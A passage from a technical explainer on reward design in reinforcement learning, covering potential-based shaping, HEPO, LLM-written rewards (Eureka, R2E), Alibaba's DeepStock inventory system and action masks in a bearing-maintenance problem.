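In general, the experience required grows in proportion to $1/p$, where $p$ is the chance of seeing the informative event. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *What Fundamental Structure in Reward Functions Enables Efficient Sparse-Reward Learning?*, derive a lower bound of this form for a related problem, in which the agent sees the reward for its action only with probability $p$. Their bound concerns hidden rewards rather than rare disasters, but the waiting time grows for the same reason in both cases.

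A larger penalty doesn't give the agent feedback any sooner. If the designer multiplies the penalty for each breakdown by ten, avoiding one has a larger effect on the agent's total reward, but the agent has the same number of breakdowns to learn from.

As an agent gets better at avoiding disasters, it sees fewer of them and has less signal to learn from. The same happens to an agent that defends a computer network as it lets fewer attacks through. On the real cart-pole, an agent typically hit the ends of the track 6 to 12 times in a training run of up to 200,000 steps, and the first few episodes usually ended that way. It then learned to stay near the centre and collected little further experience of the edges.

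After about 200 episodes, agents that normally balanced the pole well occasionally failed to raise it or ran into the end of the track. Most of these failures began with the cart close to the end. From other starting positions, the same policies performed about as well as the policies before and after them in training, so Lange and colleagues concluded that the agents were not fully reliable near the ends. If an application needed the cart to start there, they suggest regularly starting training episodes near the ends, or changing the gradual cost so that it doesn't draw the agent away from them so early.

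## Can heuristics be added to the reward without changing the goal?

A heuristic mostly helps an agent before its first success, but it can distort the policy for as long as it stays in the reward. The best-known way to prevent this distortion is to add the heuristic in a form that cancels out over a whole episode.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

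$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In potential-based shaping, the potential is the designer's estimate of how promising a state is. Ng and colleagues showed how to build a potential from the distance to a goal or from a list of subgoals. The best policy stays the same even if the designer's estimate is bad.

### Why the extra reward cancels out

Suppose the agent passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

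$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the episode goes on forever, discounting shrinks the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ to zero, provided the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer sets the final state's potential to zero. Either way, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent can't influence its starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

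The same argument works from any later state. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives a formula in which the best achievable return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ falls by $\Phi(s)$. This amount is the same for every action, so the best action does not change.

For example, three squares, A, B and C, lie in a row, with the goal just after C. Each step has a reward of −1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, which is −3 at A, −2 at B, −1 at C and 0 at the goal. Moving from A to B gives a shaping reward of $0.9 \times (-2) + 3 = 1.2$. The next two steps give 1.1 and 1, and going back from B to A gives −0.7.

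| Route | Costs only | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, goal | −2.71 | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| A, B, A, B, C, goal | −4.10 | 3.00 | −1.10 |
| Stay at A forever | −10.00 | 3.00 | −7.00 |

Without discounting, a loop earns exactly zero shaping reward, because the agent loses on the way out whatever it gained on the way in. With this shaping, the bicycle would have had nothing to gain by circling. With discounting, going from A to B and back earns $1.2 - 0.63 = 0.57$, but the 3 points of shaping reward the agent can still collect from A are worth only 2.43 after the two-step delay. The loop gives the agent part of that reward earlier without adding to it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward. A loop can generate some, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

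The shop's penalty for straying from 12 units fails because it applies every day. Suppose the designer instead turns it into a potential, $-3\,|x - 12|$, where $x$ is the level the shop last stocked up to. An agent that switches from 12 to 16 on the first day loses 12 points once. It loses nothing more while it stays at 16, and it gets the 12 points back at the end of the month, when the potential returns to zero. Holding 16 is therefore still 280 better than holding 12, even though the buyer's advice is just as wrong as before and has the same weight.

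Designers have no other general way to get this guarantee from rewards for moving between states. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* includes a proof that, apart from simple rescaling, any other added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well may still be able to add such a reward without changing which policy is best.

Expert advice often concerns actions, such as "brake here", more than states. Potentials can depend on the action too, but the agent then has to add the potential back to its value estimates before choosing, or it may choose the wrong action. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Behboudian and colleagues found that a popular method for converting arbitrary advice into potentials could change the best policy. Their remedy was to phase the advice out by the end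 of training.

### What happens when the episode ends

The final state needs a potential of zero because otherwise the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ depends on where the agent stops. Designers often get this wrong when they cut episodes off at a time limit. For example, a delivery robot with ten seconds left and no chance of arriving would use energy to get closer to the address because stopping nearby would give it a higher reward, even though this doesn't help the owner.

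*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes the standard remedy, which Marek Grześ proposed in 2017: set the potential of the last state of every episode to zero, whichever state it is. But if the task gives reward only at the goal, all failed attempts from the same start then have equal returns again, which is the problem that shaping was meant to solve. The paper's own method keeps the potentials despite the bias, which can be small when episodes are long. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the leftover term is at most 4% of the largest potential.

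Zero potential at the end can also make a disaster look attractive. Suppose there is a hole beside square A, and falling in ends the episode. The fall earns a shaping reward of $0 - (-3) = 3$, while a step towards the goal earns 1.2. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) calculates the same effect in a grid with lava. From halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earns 0.5 and the best forward step about 0.12. Over the whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same shaping reward, so which is better still depends on the ordinary reward. But at the start of training, the agent gets a large immediate reward for dying and hasn't learned what it gives up.

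The designer could add 3 to the potentials of A, B and C, making them 0, 1 and 2. Falling into the hole from A would then earn nothing. The three steps to the goal would earn 0.9, 0.8 and −2, so the agent would now be penalized for reaching the goal. Both versions contain the same advice and have the same best policy, and either could mislead an agent early in training.

### Shaping works like a better starting guess

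Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, proved that shaping does the same job as changing an agent's initial estimates. For simple Q-learning the proof takes two lines. With shaping, the agent's table changes like this:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Now add $\Phi(s)$ to both sides and write $\tilde{Q}(s,a)$ for $Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)$:

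$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde{Q}(s',a')$$

The second line is Q-learning without shaping. An agent that receives shaping rewards and starts with a table of zeros therefore learns exactly as an agent without shaping would if it started each entry at the potential of its state. The two agents also behave alike, as long as they choose actions by comparing values within a state. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) points out that later proofs about shaping rely on the same condition.

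A good starting guess can greatly reduce exploration. On the 20-press lock, with a reward of −1 for every press and no discounting, an agent whose value estimates started at zero needed up to 651 presses. Suppose the starting guess is instead a potential equal to minus the number of right presses still needed, which the designer can write down without knowing which buttons are right. A right press then leaves its estimate unchanged, while a wrong press lowers its estimate to −21, below that of the other button. The agent therefore makes each of the 20 possible mistakes at most once. In the worst case, the failed attempts take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 presses and opening the lock takes 20 more, for a total of 230.

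That potential is perfect because it equals the true value of every state, but the agent still makes mistakes. With shaping and all values starting at zero, a correct press gets a reward of zero and looks no better than a button the agent hasn't tried. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that an agent's ability to exploit even a perfect potential depends on its initial values. With discounting, starting slightly below zero works best, because a correct action then stands out the first time the agent tries it. Starting far too low is as harmful here as it was with a penalty for every step.

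Wiewiora suggested setting the initial values directly, as a simpler method than shaping. This is easy when the values are stored in a table, but a neural network has no separate entry for each state, so shaping is often the more practical way to supply the same initial guess.

### How much can shaping speed up learning?

The cancellation proof concerns the best policy, which an agent may never reach, and doesn't cover how long training takes. Dai and Walter proved one of the few results on training time, using a measure they call the maximum expected hitting cost.

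Let $r_{\max}$ be the highest possible reward for a step. The agent falls short of it by $r_{\max} - r_t$ on each step. For any two states $s$ and $s'$, find the policy that gets from one to the other with the smallest expected total shortfall, and then take the worst pair:

$$\kappa = \max_{s,\,s'}\; \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} (r_{\max} - r_t)\right]$$

where $h$ is the number of steps the journey takes. For UCRL2, an algorithm that assumes the best about anything it is unsure of, they proved an upper limit on how much reward it loses while learning. The limit grows in proportion to $\kappa$ once $\kappa$ exceeds 1.

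Shaping can at most halve or double $\kappa$. Suppose the worst journey costs 10 and the return journey costs 2. Raising the potential of the destination by 4 makes both journeys cost 6. Shaping adds to one direction whatever it subtracts from the other, so the two costs always total 12 and the larger can't fall below 6. If the return journey had cost 0, the worst cost could have fallen from 10 to 5, the greatest reduction possible. Removing a potential is also shaping, so it can't more than halve $\kappa$, which means that adding one can't more than double it. The theorem requires $\kappa$ to be finite and the best long-run average reward to be below $r_{\max}$.

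Dai (2022) called the limit surprising in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*. It applies to a guarantee for certain algorithms that already explore thoroughly, in tasks where the agent maximises its average reward, so it doesn't rule out shaping cutting training time by more than half. Dai and Walter thought that shaping might matter more with discounted rewards or cruder exploration. Results from the laser game support this, since all five algorithms failed without shaping and succeeded with it. Even on the lock, the worst case fell by nearly a factor of three.

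### Requiring an improvement over the heuristic

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2024), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, argue that keeping the optimum unchanged is the wrong aim when training data are limited. A designer adds a heuristic to get a better policy by the end of training, and a guarantee about unlimited training doesn't ensure that.

They write $J$ as a score to maximise, such as distance travelled or the chance of completing the task. Let $\pi_H$ be a policy trained on the heuristic reward alone. Their method, HEPO, looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

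$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_H)$$

To enforce the constraint, HEPO gives the task reward an adjustable extra weight $\alpha$, which is never negative. If $r$ is the task reward for a step and $h$ the heuristic reward, the policy trains on $(1 + \alpha)\,r + h$. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Collect half of the attempts with $\pi$ and half with $\pi_H$.
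2. Update both policies on all the attempts, $\pi_H$ with the heuristic reward and $\pi$ with the weighted sum.
3. Estimate how far $\pi$ is ahead of $\pi_H$ on the task, and change the weight to $\alpha - \eta\,\big(J(\pi) - J(\pi_H)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, or to zero if that is negative.

Suppose $\pi$ opens a cabinet in 30% of attempts and $\pi_H$ does so in 50%. With a step size of 1, $\alpha$ rises by 0.2 a round, so after five rounds the task reward counts double. Once $\pi$ reaches 60%, $\alpha$ falls by 0.1 a round and the heuristic gradually regains influence.

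Training two policies would normally take twice the data. HEPO avoids this by having each policy also learn from the other's attempts, with a correction for how likely it would have been to choose the same actions. It uses the same total number of attempts as ordinary PPO, on which Lee and colleagues built it. HEPO does need memory for two policies, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge could be an obstacle with large language models.

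The constraint matters only while learning is imperfect. A policy that maximises $J + H$ scores at least as high on that sum as $\pi_H$ does. It can't score higher on $H$, because $\pi_H$ maximises $H$. It must therefore score at least as high on $J$, which satisfies the constraint. Potential-based shaping is nearly the opposite of HEPO in this respect, because it has a guarantee at the optimum but none during learning.

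In the shop with $k = 3$, HEPO would therefore not correct the buyer. The buyer recommends 12 units, $J + H$ is also highest at 12, and holding 12 meets the constraint exactly. Lee and colleagues say they have no proof that HEPO converges to the best policy.

### Results on 29 robot tasks

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on nine simulated tasks from Isaac Gym, such as walking, flying a helicopter and handling objects, and on 20 two-handed tasks from Bi-DexHands. Both benchmarks come with carefully engineered heuristic rewards. The task reward was progress for the robots that travel, and 1 for success or 0 for failure in the handling tasks. They trained each method five times on each task.

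In the table, a score of 0 is the performance of a policy that acts at random, and a score of 1 is the average performance of a policy trained only on the heuristic. The scores are averages over the middle half of all runs, which limits the effect of extreme results.

| Training reward or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Task reward only (J-only) | 0.17 |
| Heuristic only (H-only) | 0.98 |
| Weighted sum of both (J+H) | 0.84 |
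| Potential-based shaping | 0.02 |
| HuRL, which changes the heuristic's weight on a schedule | 0.70 |
| EIPO | 0.27 |
| HEPO | 1.13 |

Agents trained on the task reward alone learned little, as expected on tasks where a beginner almost never succeeds. Agents trained only on the heuristic reward did better than those trained on the sum of the two rewards. Lee and colleagues suggest that no single weighting of the two suited all 29 tasks. HEPO outperformed heuristic-only training with a probability of 62%, a statistically significant but modest advantage.

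The result for potential-based shaping is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used the heuristic reward itself as the potential. A potential should estimate how well the rest of the episode will go, and a single step's heuristic reward is often a poor estimate of that. If the heuristic reward is a robot's speed, for example, a robot running steadily at 5 metres a second earns a shaping reward of $0.99 \times 5 - 5 = -0.05$ on every step, although it earned something earlier for speeding up. A robot standing still earns 0. A potential designed for each task might have worked much better. Lee and colleagues conclude that the guarantee of an unchanged optimum "rarely holds in practice", but the theorem can still be true of these tasks, because the agents stopped training far from any optimum.

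Carefully engineered heuristics take a lot of effort, so Lee and colleagues also asked twelve graduate students, with varying experience of machine learning and robotics, to write rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Each student had little time to write a reward, train a policy, watch the videos and revise the reward. Half of them used HEPO and half used PPO, so that the rewards wouldn't all suit one algorithm. The researchers then trained both algorithms on all twelve final rewards.

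HEPO did better than PPO on nine of the twelve heuristics, and both algorithms scored zero on the other three. The typical score was 0.94 for HEPO and 0.44 for PPO trained on the heuristic alone, where 1 is PPO's score with the benchmark's own heuristic. One student had set the penalty for large movements to 1, where the benchmark uses 7.5. With that reward, PPO scored 0.30 and HEPO scored 1.68. This suggests that HEPO is less sensitive to badly chosen weights, which designers find hard to set.

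Increasing the weight of the task reward did not help when the heuristic encouraged the wrong behavior. Two of the three failed rewards had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. A policy that never opens the cabinet earns no task reward, so giving that reward more weight has no effect.

The study covers a single task, and the benchmark's heuristic may have been easy to beat on it. Even PPO scored about 1.5 or more with five of the twelve student rewards.

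### Which policy should the agent have to beat?

HEPO grew out of EIPO, which Chen and colleagues published in 2022 to stop agents from exploiting exploration bonuses, extra rewards for visiting unfamiliar states. EIPO also maximises $J + H$ under a constraint, but the agent has to do at least as well as a policy $\pi_J$ trained on the task reward alone:

$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_J)$$

If $\pi_J$ eventually becomes optimal, $\pi$ must too. On the robot tasks, however, $\pi_J$ was hardly better than acting at random, so $\pi$ could beat it and still perform poorly.

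EIPO also collects data by switching between its two policies instead of running both in every round. Lee and colleagues tested each change separately within HEPO on three tasks: a four-legged walker, the cabinet and a robot hand. With $\pi_J$ as the standard, the agents did better than with task-only training but sometimes worse than with heuristic-only training. Switching between the policies also worsened performance, perhaps because each policy then had to learn from whole batches of attempts unlike its own.

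EIPO would suit the shop better. The shop's costs are dense, so a policy trained on them alone learns to hold 16. EIPO's constraint then rules out holding the buyer's 12, which HEPO's constraint permits. In general, the choice between the two constraints depends on whether the plain reward or the heuristic produces the better policy in the training time available, which a designer can find out by training once on each.

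### Train on the heuristic, then on the plain goal

Another approach is to let the heuristic distort the reward early in training and then remove the heuristic, as Lange and colleagues did with the cart-pole. *AlphaCNOT* (Cossio, Lizzio Bosco and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with training on the heuristic throughout.

Their agent simplifies quantum circuits made of CNOT gates. Each gate acts on two quantum bits (qubits) and is particularly prone to error, so a circuit with fewer gates is better. A grid of zeros and ones describes what a circuit does. Each gate adds one row to another, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, and the agent has to reach the grid with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere using as few gates as possible.

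The plain reward is 1 for reaching that grid and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent would almost never earn it, so Cossio and colleagues began with a heuristic reward based on the number of wrong entries. This risks teaching the agent to be greedy. Suppose a five-qubit grid is correct except that rows 3, 4 and 5 each have an extra 1 in each of the first two columns. Correcting the six entries one at a time takes six gates. A five-gate solution first adds row 2 to row 1, which creates a seventh error. It then adds the new row 1 to each of the three faulty rows, correcting two entries at a time, and adds row 2 to row 1 again to remove the error made at the start.

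For circuits in which any two qubits can interact, the researchers trained one agent on the heuristic throughout. They trained another for the same number of steps, half on the heuristic and half on the plain reward. The table gives the average number of gates over the same 100 circuits.

| Qubits | Heuristic throughout, one try | Heuristic then plain, one try | Heuristic throughout, best of 100 | Heuristic then plain, best of 100 | Fewest possible |
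|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.32 | 5.29 | 5.32 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
| 5 | 8.42 | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.06 | 8.01 |
| 6 | 12.07 | 11.50 | 11.38 | 10.97 | 10.64 |
| 7 | 16.79 | 16.15 | 15.49 | 14.99 | unknown |
| 8 | 23.28 | 23.05 | 20.11 | 20.62 | unknown |

Switching to the plain reward helped in nine of the ten comparisons. The gains were at most about 5%, but little improvement is possible near the optimum. At six qubits, taking the best of 100 tries, the switch removed more than half of the gates above the minimum possible. The exception was the largest problem with 100 tries, where the agent trained on the heuristic throughout did slightly better. Perhaps the other agent hadn't learned enough before the switch, though Cossio and colleagues don't test this.

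On circuits where only certain qubits can interact, the agents trained with the heuristic in their reward for the first 80% of training. Their solutions became 9% to 15% shorter after it was removed. This comparison is between the same agents before and after the change, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

The agent also plans ahead by searching through possible sequences of gates, and this mattered more than the reward did. At five qubits, cutting the search from 50 simulated sequences per decision to one raised the average number of gates from 8.11 to 9.59. With only one sequence, switching rewards made almost no difference (the average was 9.63 with the heuristic throughout). An agent that can't look ahead may be unable to find the solutions that only the plain reward favours.

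Such an agent can also get started without a heuristic. Earlier researchers trained one on this problem with the plain reward alone, by giving it easy circuits first and harder ones later. Cossio and colleagues used the heuristic to avoid deciding which circuits are easy.

### Let a language model write the heuristic

The remaining option is to keep the heuristic in the reward throughout training, but choose it by how well the trained agent achieves the original goal. This is the optimal reward problem again, except that language models can now write the candidate rewards as code, so the designer no longer has to draw up a short, regular list of them as in Hungry-Thirsty.

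Eureka (Ma et al., 2024) established the method. A language model reads a task description and the simulator's code, then writes a batch of reward functions. A separate agent trains on each one. The program picks the reward function whose agent did best at the task and returns it to the language model, with feedback on the training, as the basis for the next batch.

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *R2E* that Eureka builds on the best reward from the latest batch even if an earlier batch contained a better one. R2E keeps the five best rewards found so far and gives the language model separate instructions to write unusual new rewards, cautiously repair the current best, and combine two good ones. The search shifts from novelty towards repair and combination as it goes on. A full search trains agents on 80 rewards, 16 in each of five rounds, and then trains five new agents on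 the winner to check that its score wasn't luck.

The task score is used only to select rewards, and the agents never receive it while they learn. On six Isaac Gym tasks, Chang and colleagues compared the results with those from training on a sparse reward for completing the task and on the benchmark's human-written heuristics. They used the same language model for Eureka and R2E.

| Task | Sparse reward | Human heuristic | Eureka | R2E |
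|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walker (Ant) | 1.00 | 6.33 | 6.59 | 7.26 |
| Robot dog (Anymal) | −1.96 | −0.023 | −0.025 | −0.014 |
| Quadcopter | −0.345 | −0.091 | −0.042 | −0.021 |
| Robot hand (Allegro) | 0.06 | 11.37 | 19.24 | 23.45 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Robot hand (Shadow) | 0.05 | 6.94 | 4.93 | 8.96 |

Higher is better in every row, and the units differ between tasks. Chang and colleagues report an average score of 2.49 for R2E and 1.46 for Eureka, on a scale where the sparse reward scores 0 and the human heuristic scores 1. The cabinet task raises both averages considerably, because the human heuristic was so poor there that R2E scored about 8. Without that task, the averages fall to about 1.36 and 1.13. R2E still beat the human heuristic on all six tasks, while Eureka fell below it on the robot dog and the Shadow hand.

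Choosing rewards by task success removes much of the guesswork from reward design, but it takes many training runs. On a two-handed task with a pen, the success rate was 39% after one round of 16 rewards, 65% after three rounds and 90% after five. Two more rounds raised it only to 92%. HEPO instead adjusts the influence of a single heuristic within one run.

The search can also lack a useful signal from the score, which is the problem the heuristics are meant to solve. On a task in which two hands lift an object together, every reward in the first round produced agents that scored zero, so the program could not use the scores to identify the reward closest to working. The language model found a usable reward in a later round by analysing the failed ones, but this relied on the model's knowledge of the task rather than on any signal from the score.

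The winning reward is also only as good as the score used to select it. Chang and colleagues judged the four-legged walker by its forward speed. If a fast gait would wear out a real robot's joints, the search would not reject a reward for producing it, so the designer still has to penalize that wear in the score.

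## Can expert knowledge go into the policy instead of the reward?

A designer can build an expert's rule into the policy, where it affects how the agent turns its observations into an action, without rewarding the agent for following it. The reward then records only costs. Researchers have tried this in stock control and machine maintenance, where the main costs are known and good rules already exist.

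### Learning an ordering rule through the reward

Earlier work on stock control put the rules in the reward. In *Reward shaping to improve the performance of deep reinforcement learning*, De Moor, Gijsbrechts and Boute (2022) trained a deep Q-network (DQN) to order perishable goods. A DQN replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network. Each unit ordered cost 3, each unit left over cost 1, each lost sale cost 5, and each unit that spoiled cost 7 or 10.

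Two existing rules served as teachers. The simpler one, called base stock, orders enough to bring the total stock, both on hand and in transit, up to a fixed level. The other, which was the best rule known for this problem, also estimates how much stock will spoil before the order arrives.

The researchers used a form of potential-based shaping that scores actions as well as states. An order's potential was −50 times the number of units by which it differed from the teacher's order. To calculate the shaping reward, they divided the previous order's potential by the discount factor, 0.99, and subtracted the result from the current order's potential.

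Suppose the agent once orders two units more than the teacher, then matches the teacher's orders. It loses 100 on the first order and gets back about 101 one period later, which discounts back to exactly 100. The advice therefore leaves the total discounted reward unchanged, but an untrained agent receives the penalty before the refund. The formal guarantee applies only to a fixed policy, and this one changed throughout training.

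For goods that last two periods, the researchers compared eight combinations of delivery time, spoilage cost and whether customers take the oldest or newest items first. Without shaping, the agent beat the base-stock rule in most cases, and shaping with that rule made no significant difference to the best policy. Shaping with the better rule clearly helped, and the agent beat that rule in four of the eight cases.

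With lifetimes of three to five periods, the base-stock rule often beat the unshaped agent. An agent shaped with that rule did better than the unshaped one and usually beat the base-stock rule too. But even the shaped agents seldom beat the better rule.

These results compare the best of 50 trained networks for each method. A company that trains only a few networks might gain more from shaping, because it also reduced the average cost and the variation between networks. Even the weaker teacher sped up learning. However, the designer still had to choose the weight by experiment, and the chosen value of 50 is ten times the cost of a lost sale.

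### Let the network choose a target

DeepStock, the system that Xie and colleagues developed with Alibaba, builds the base-stock idea into the policy. It calculates an order in four steps:

1. The network receives the product's stock level, the deliveries already on their way, and other information such as forecasts and promotions.
2. It outputs a target for total stock.
3. The program adds up the stock held and on the way.
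4. It orders the difference between the target and that total, or nothing if the difference is negative.

If $I$ is the stock information, $x$ is everything else the network receives and $T$ is its target, the order is

$$q = \max\big(T(I, x) - \text{total}(I),\; 0\big)$$

Suppose a warehouse has 30 units on the shelf and 20 on the way, and the network sets a target of 80. The order is 80 − 50 = 30. With another 10 units on the way, the same target would produce an order of 20. A target of 45 would produce no order.

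An ordinary network outputs the order quantity directly, so it has to learn from experience that stock on the way reduces the need to order. At the start of training it may order 30 units every time, however full the warehouse is. With the formula, a network that always outputs 80 already orders less as stock builds up.

Xie and colleagues call this a policy regularisation. Their second regularisation helps a single network handle products with very different sales. The network outputs five coefficients. The program multiplies them respectively by short-term and long-term past demand, short-term and long-term forecast demand, and the constant 1, then adds the results.

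For example, suppose the four demand figures are 70, 60, 90 and 80 units, and the coefficients are 0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 5. The sum is 14 + 6 + 54 + 24 + 5 = 103. When the two regularisations are combined, the target is 103, so a warehouse with 50 units held or on the way orders 53. For a product with 100 times the demand, the same coefficients give a target of 9,805, so the network doesn't have to learn each product's scale separately.

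Neither formula restricts which policies the network can represent in principle. Suppose the best policy were to order 10 units regardless of stock. The network takes the stock as input, so under the first formula it could set a target of 60 when the total is 50 and a target of 90 when the total is 80. In general, a target of $q + \text{total}(I)$ produces an order of $q$, for any $q$. The network can undo the second formula by setting the first four coefficients to zero and using the fifth as its answer.

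This argument assumes that the network can output any number it needs. In the synthetic experiments, the researchers capped both targets and orders at 100, so the target formula couldn't raise total stock above 100. The cap probably didn't matter, since demand was typically around 10 units a day and stock arrived a day after each order.

### Does the target formula help?

Xie and colleagues tested the target formula with three learning methods: DDPG, PPO and a differentiable simulator. The simulator replays recorded demand and calculates directly how small changes to the network would alter the total cost. It can do this because the recorded demand doesn't depend on what the agent orders.

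All the agents trained on the cost of unmet demand and leftover stock, without any payment for following the base-stock rule. The table gives the extra cost on new demand data, compared with the best policy for someone who knows how demand behaves. (For the related-demand cases, the researchers estimated that benchmark.)

| Demand and number of recorded histories | Method | Network outputs the order | Network outputs a target |
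|---|---|---|---|
| Independent each day, 20 | DDPG | 8.9% | 7.9% |
| | PPO | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| | Simulator | 44.6% | 26.4% |
| Related from day to day, 20 | DDPG | 12.7% | 7.5% |
| | PPO | 19.4% | 10.7% |
| | Simulator | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| Related from day to day, 10 | DDPG | 15.1% | 8.3% |
| | PPO | 16.8% | 10.9% |
| | Simulator | 9.5% | 9.7% |

The formula helped in eight of the nine comparisons. The difference in the ninth was tiny and may be due to chance, since each figure is an average over only three tuning searches. For DDPG, the researchers found that the formula kept stock within a narrower range, so the agent visited each stock level more often and learned its costs faster.

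Using the target formula also reduced the search for good hyperparameters. With independent demand, DDPG needed 17 combinations of settings before it outperformed the simulator method, and PPO needed 32. With the formula, those numbers fell to 11 and 7. One trial at Alibaba takes about 24 hours, so running ten fewer trials in sequence would save about ten days.

The researchers gave each version ten trials on Alibaba's own data. The next table compares these versions with DDPG using both formulas. Each score combines stockouts and turnover time at the company's exchange rate and is in percentage points of stockouts, so lower is better.

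| Formulas in the policy | DDPG | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Target stock | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Demand coefficients | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Both | 0 | 2.0 |

DDPG did much worse than the simulator method without the formulas, but better with them. Ten trials may have been too few for plain DDPG, but a company that can run only ten has the same problem. Adding the coefficients made the simulator method worse, so the same expert knowledge does not help every learner.

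### From a pilot to every product on Tmall

Alibaba first tried DDPG with the formulas on 10% of the imported products on its Tmall shopping platform in July 2024. Compared with the other imported products, the trial products' average stockout rate fell by 0.83 percentage points and turnover time by 9.5 days. The company had chosen products with stock problems, so the new policy had more to improve, and some products might have recovered without it.

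In April 2025 the company extended the system to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. To estimate the effect, it simulated what the old policies would have ordered under the same conditions. Turnover time was one day shorter with the new system for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no noticeable difference in stockouts. Among domestic products, it was about four days shorter for the best sellers and 0.6 days shorter for the slowest.

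By October 2025 DeepStock was ordering every product that Alibaba stocks for Tmall. It uses a single model for all of them, whereas Alibaba's earlier reinforcement learning system needed separate models for different groups of products. The researchers had also improved the input data and used larger networks, and nobody ran the new system without the formulas on live orders, so we can't tell from the rollout how much the formulas contributed.

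### Penalising policies that make no sense

A less specific kind of expert knowledge concerns the shape of a good policy. For many inventory problems, theorists have proved that the best order size never increases as the stock on hand increases. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) built such properties into the training of a network at Amazon. Xie and colleagues describe the method as a penalty for violating them.

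For example, a network that orders 30 units when it has 50 in stock, but 34 when it has 55, would incur a penalty. It would not if the second order were 27 or 25. DeepStock's formula assumes that each extra unit in stock reduces the order by one, whereas the penalty lets the network learn the size of the reduction. Unlike the shop's penalty for straying from 12, it doesn't favour any particular stock level.

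The penalty still changes the network's objective, so a designer has to choose its strength. If the property doesn't hold in the real business, a strong penalty can rule out the best policy, whereas a DeepStock network can learn to cancel its formula without being penalised.

Maggiar and colleagues, who also used a differentiable simulator, report that adding the known properties can make a policy more robust on new data, and they illustrate this with realistic demand. But they also found that networks trained without these properties learned many of them anyway, and matched or beat established rules on a range of inventory problems.

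Expert structure is most useful when data or tuning time is short. With enough data, a network may not need it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks* (2023), networks trained through a simulator came within 0.03% of the lowest possible cost on average, for a single shop whose customers wait when it runs out of stock. They took less than four minutes on average to get within 1%. Xie and colleagues also found that this training method did very well when it had many demand histories.

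### Forbid waiting when a part is nearly worn out

A designer can also forbid some actions with an action mask, which removes them from the agent's choices both during training and afterwards. *Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) compared a mask with a larger failure penalty on a maintenance problem.

Six bearings run side by side for 8,000 steps. Unserviced, they last between 515 and 2,803 steps, and a single crew can service one bearing per step. A working bearing costs 1 per step to run, a service costs 25, and the researchers varied the cost of a failure from 100 to 10,000. They tried two changes to ordinary training:

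- **Larger penalty:** multiply the failure cost by 10 during training.
- **Mask:** forbid waiting whenever a working bearing has less than 25% of its life left, both in training and in use.

Every policy was judged on the original costs. In the table, the number in brackets is the average number of failures. The planner searches 20 steps ahead for the cheapest schedule with no failures. The bearings wear out exactly the same way after each service.

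| Method | Failure costs 1,000 | Failure costs 5,000 | Failure costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 13,534 (6.0) | 37,534 (6.0) | 66,856 (5.7) |
| DQN, larger penalty | 13,534 (6.0) | 37,534 (6.0) | 65,744 (4.7) |
| DQN, mask | 40,928 (5.0) | 58,577 (4.7) | 83,458 (4.3) |
| PPO | 25,330 (5.1) | 47,427 (2.6) | 54,780 (1.2) |
| PPO, larger penalty | 28,033 (3.9) | 47,048 (2.2) | 55,429 (1.5) |
| PPO, mask | 54,924 (2.3) | 58,846 (0.0) | 73,921 (1.1) |
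| Planner | 49,176 (0) | 49,176 (0) | 49,176 (0) |

DQN's costs were low because it let every bearing fail. Under this cost function, a failed bearing no longer costs anything to run, and a working one earns nothing. Letting all six fail costs 7,534 in running costs plus the cost of six failures. This total is less than the planner's 49,176 as long as each failure costs less than about 6,940.

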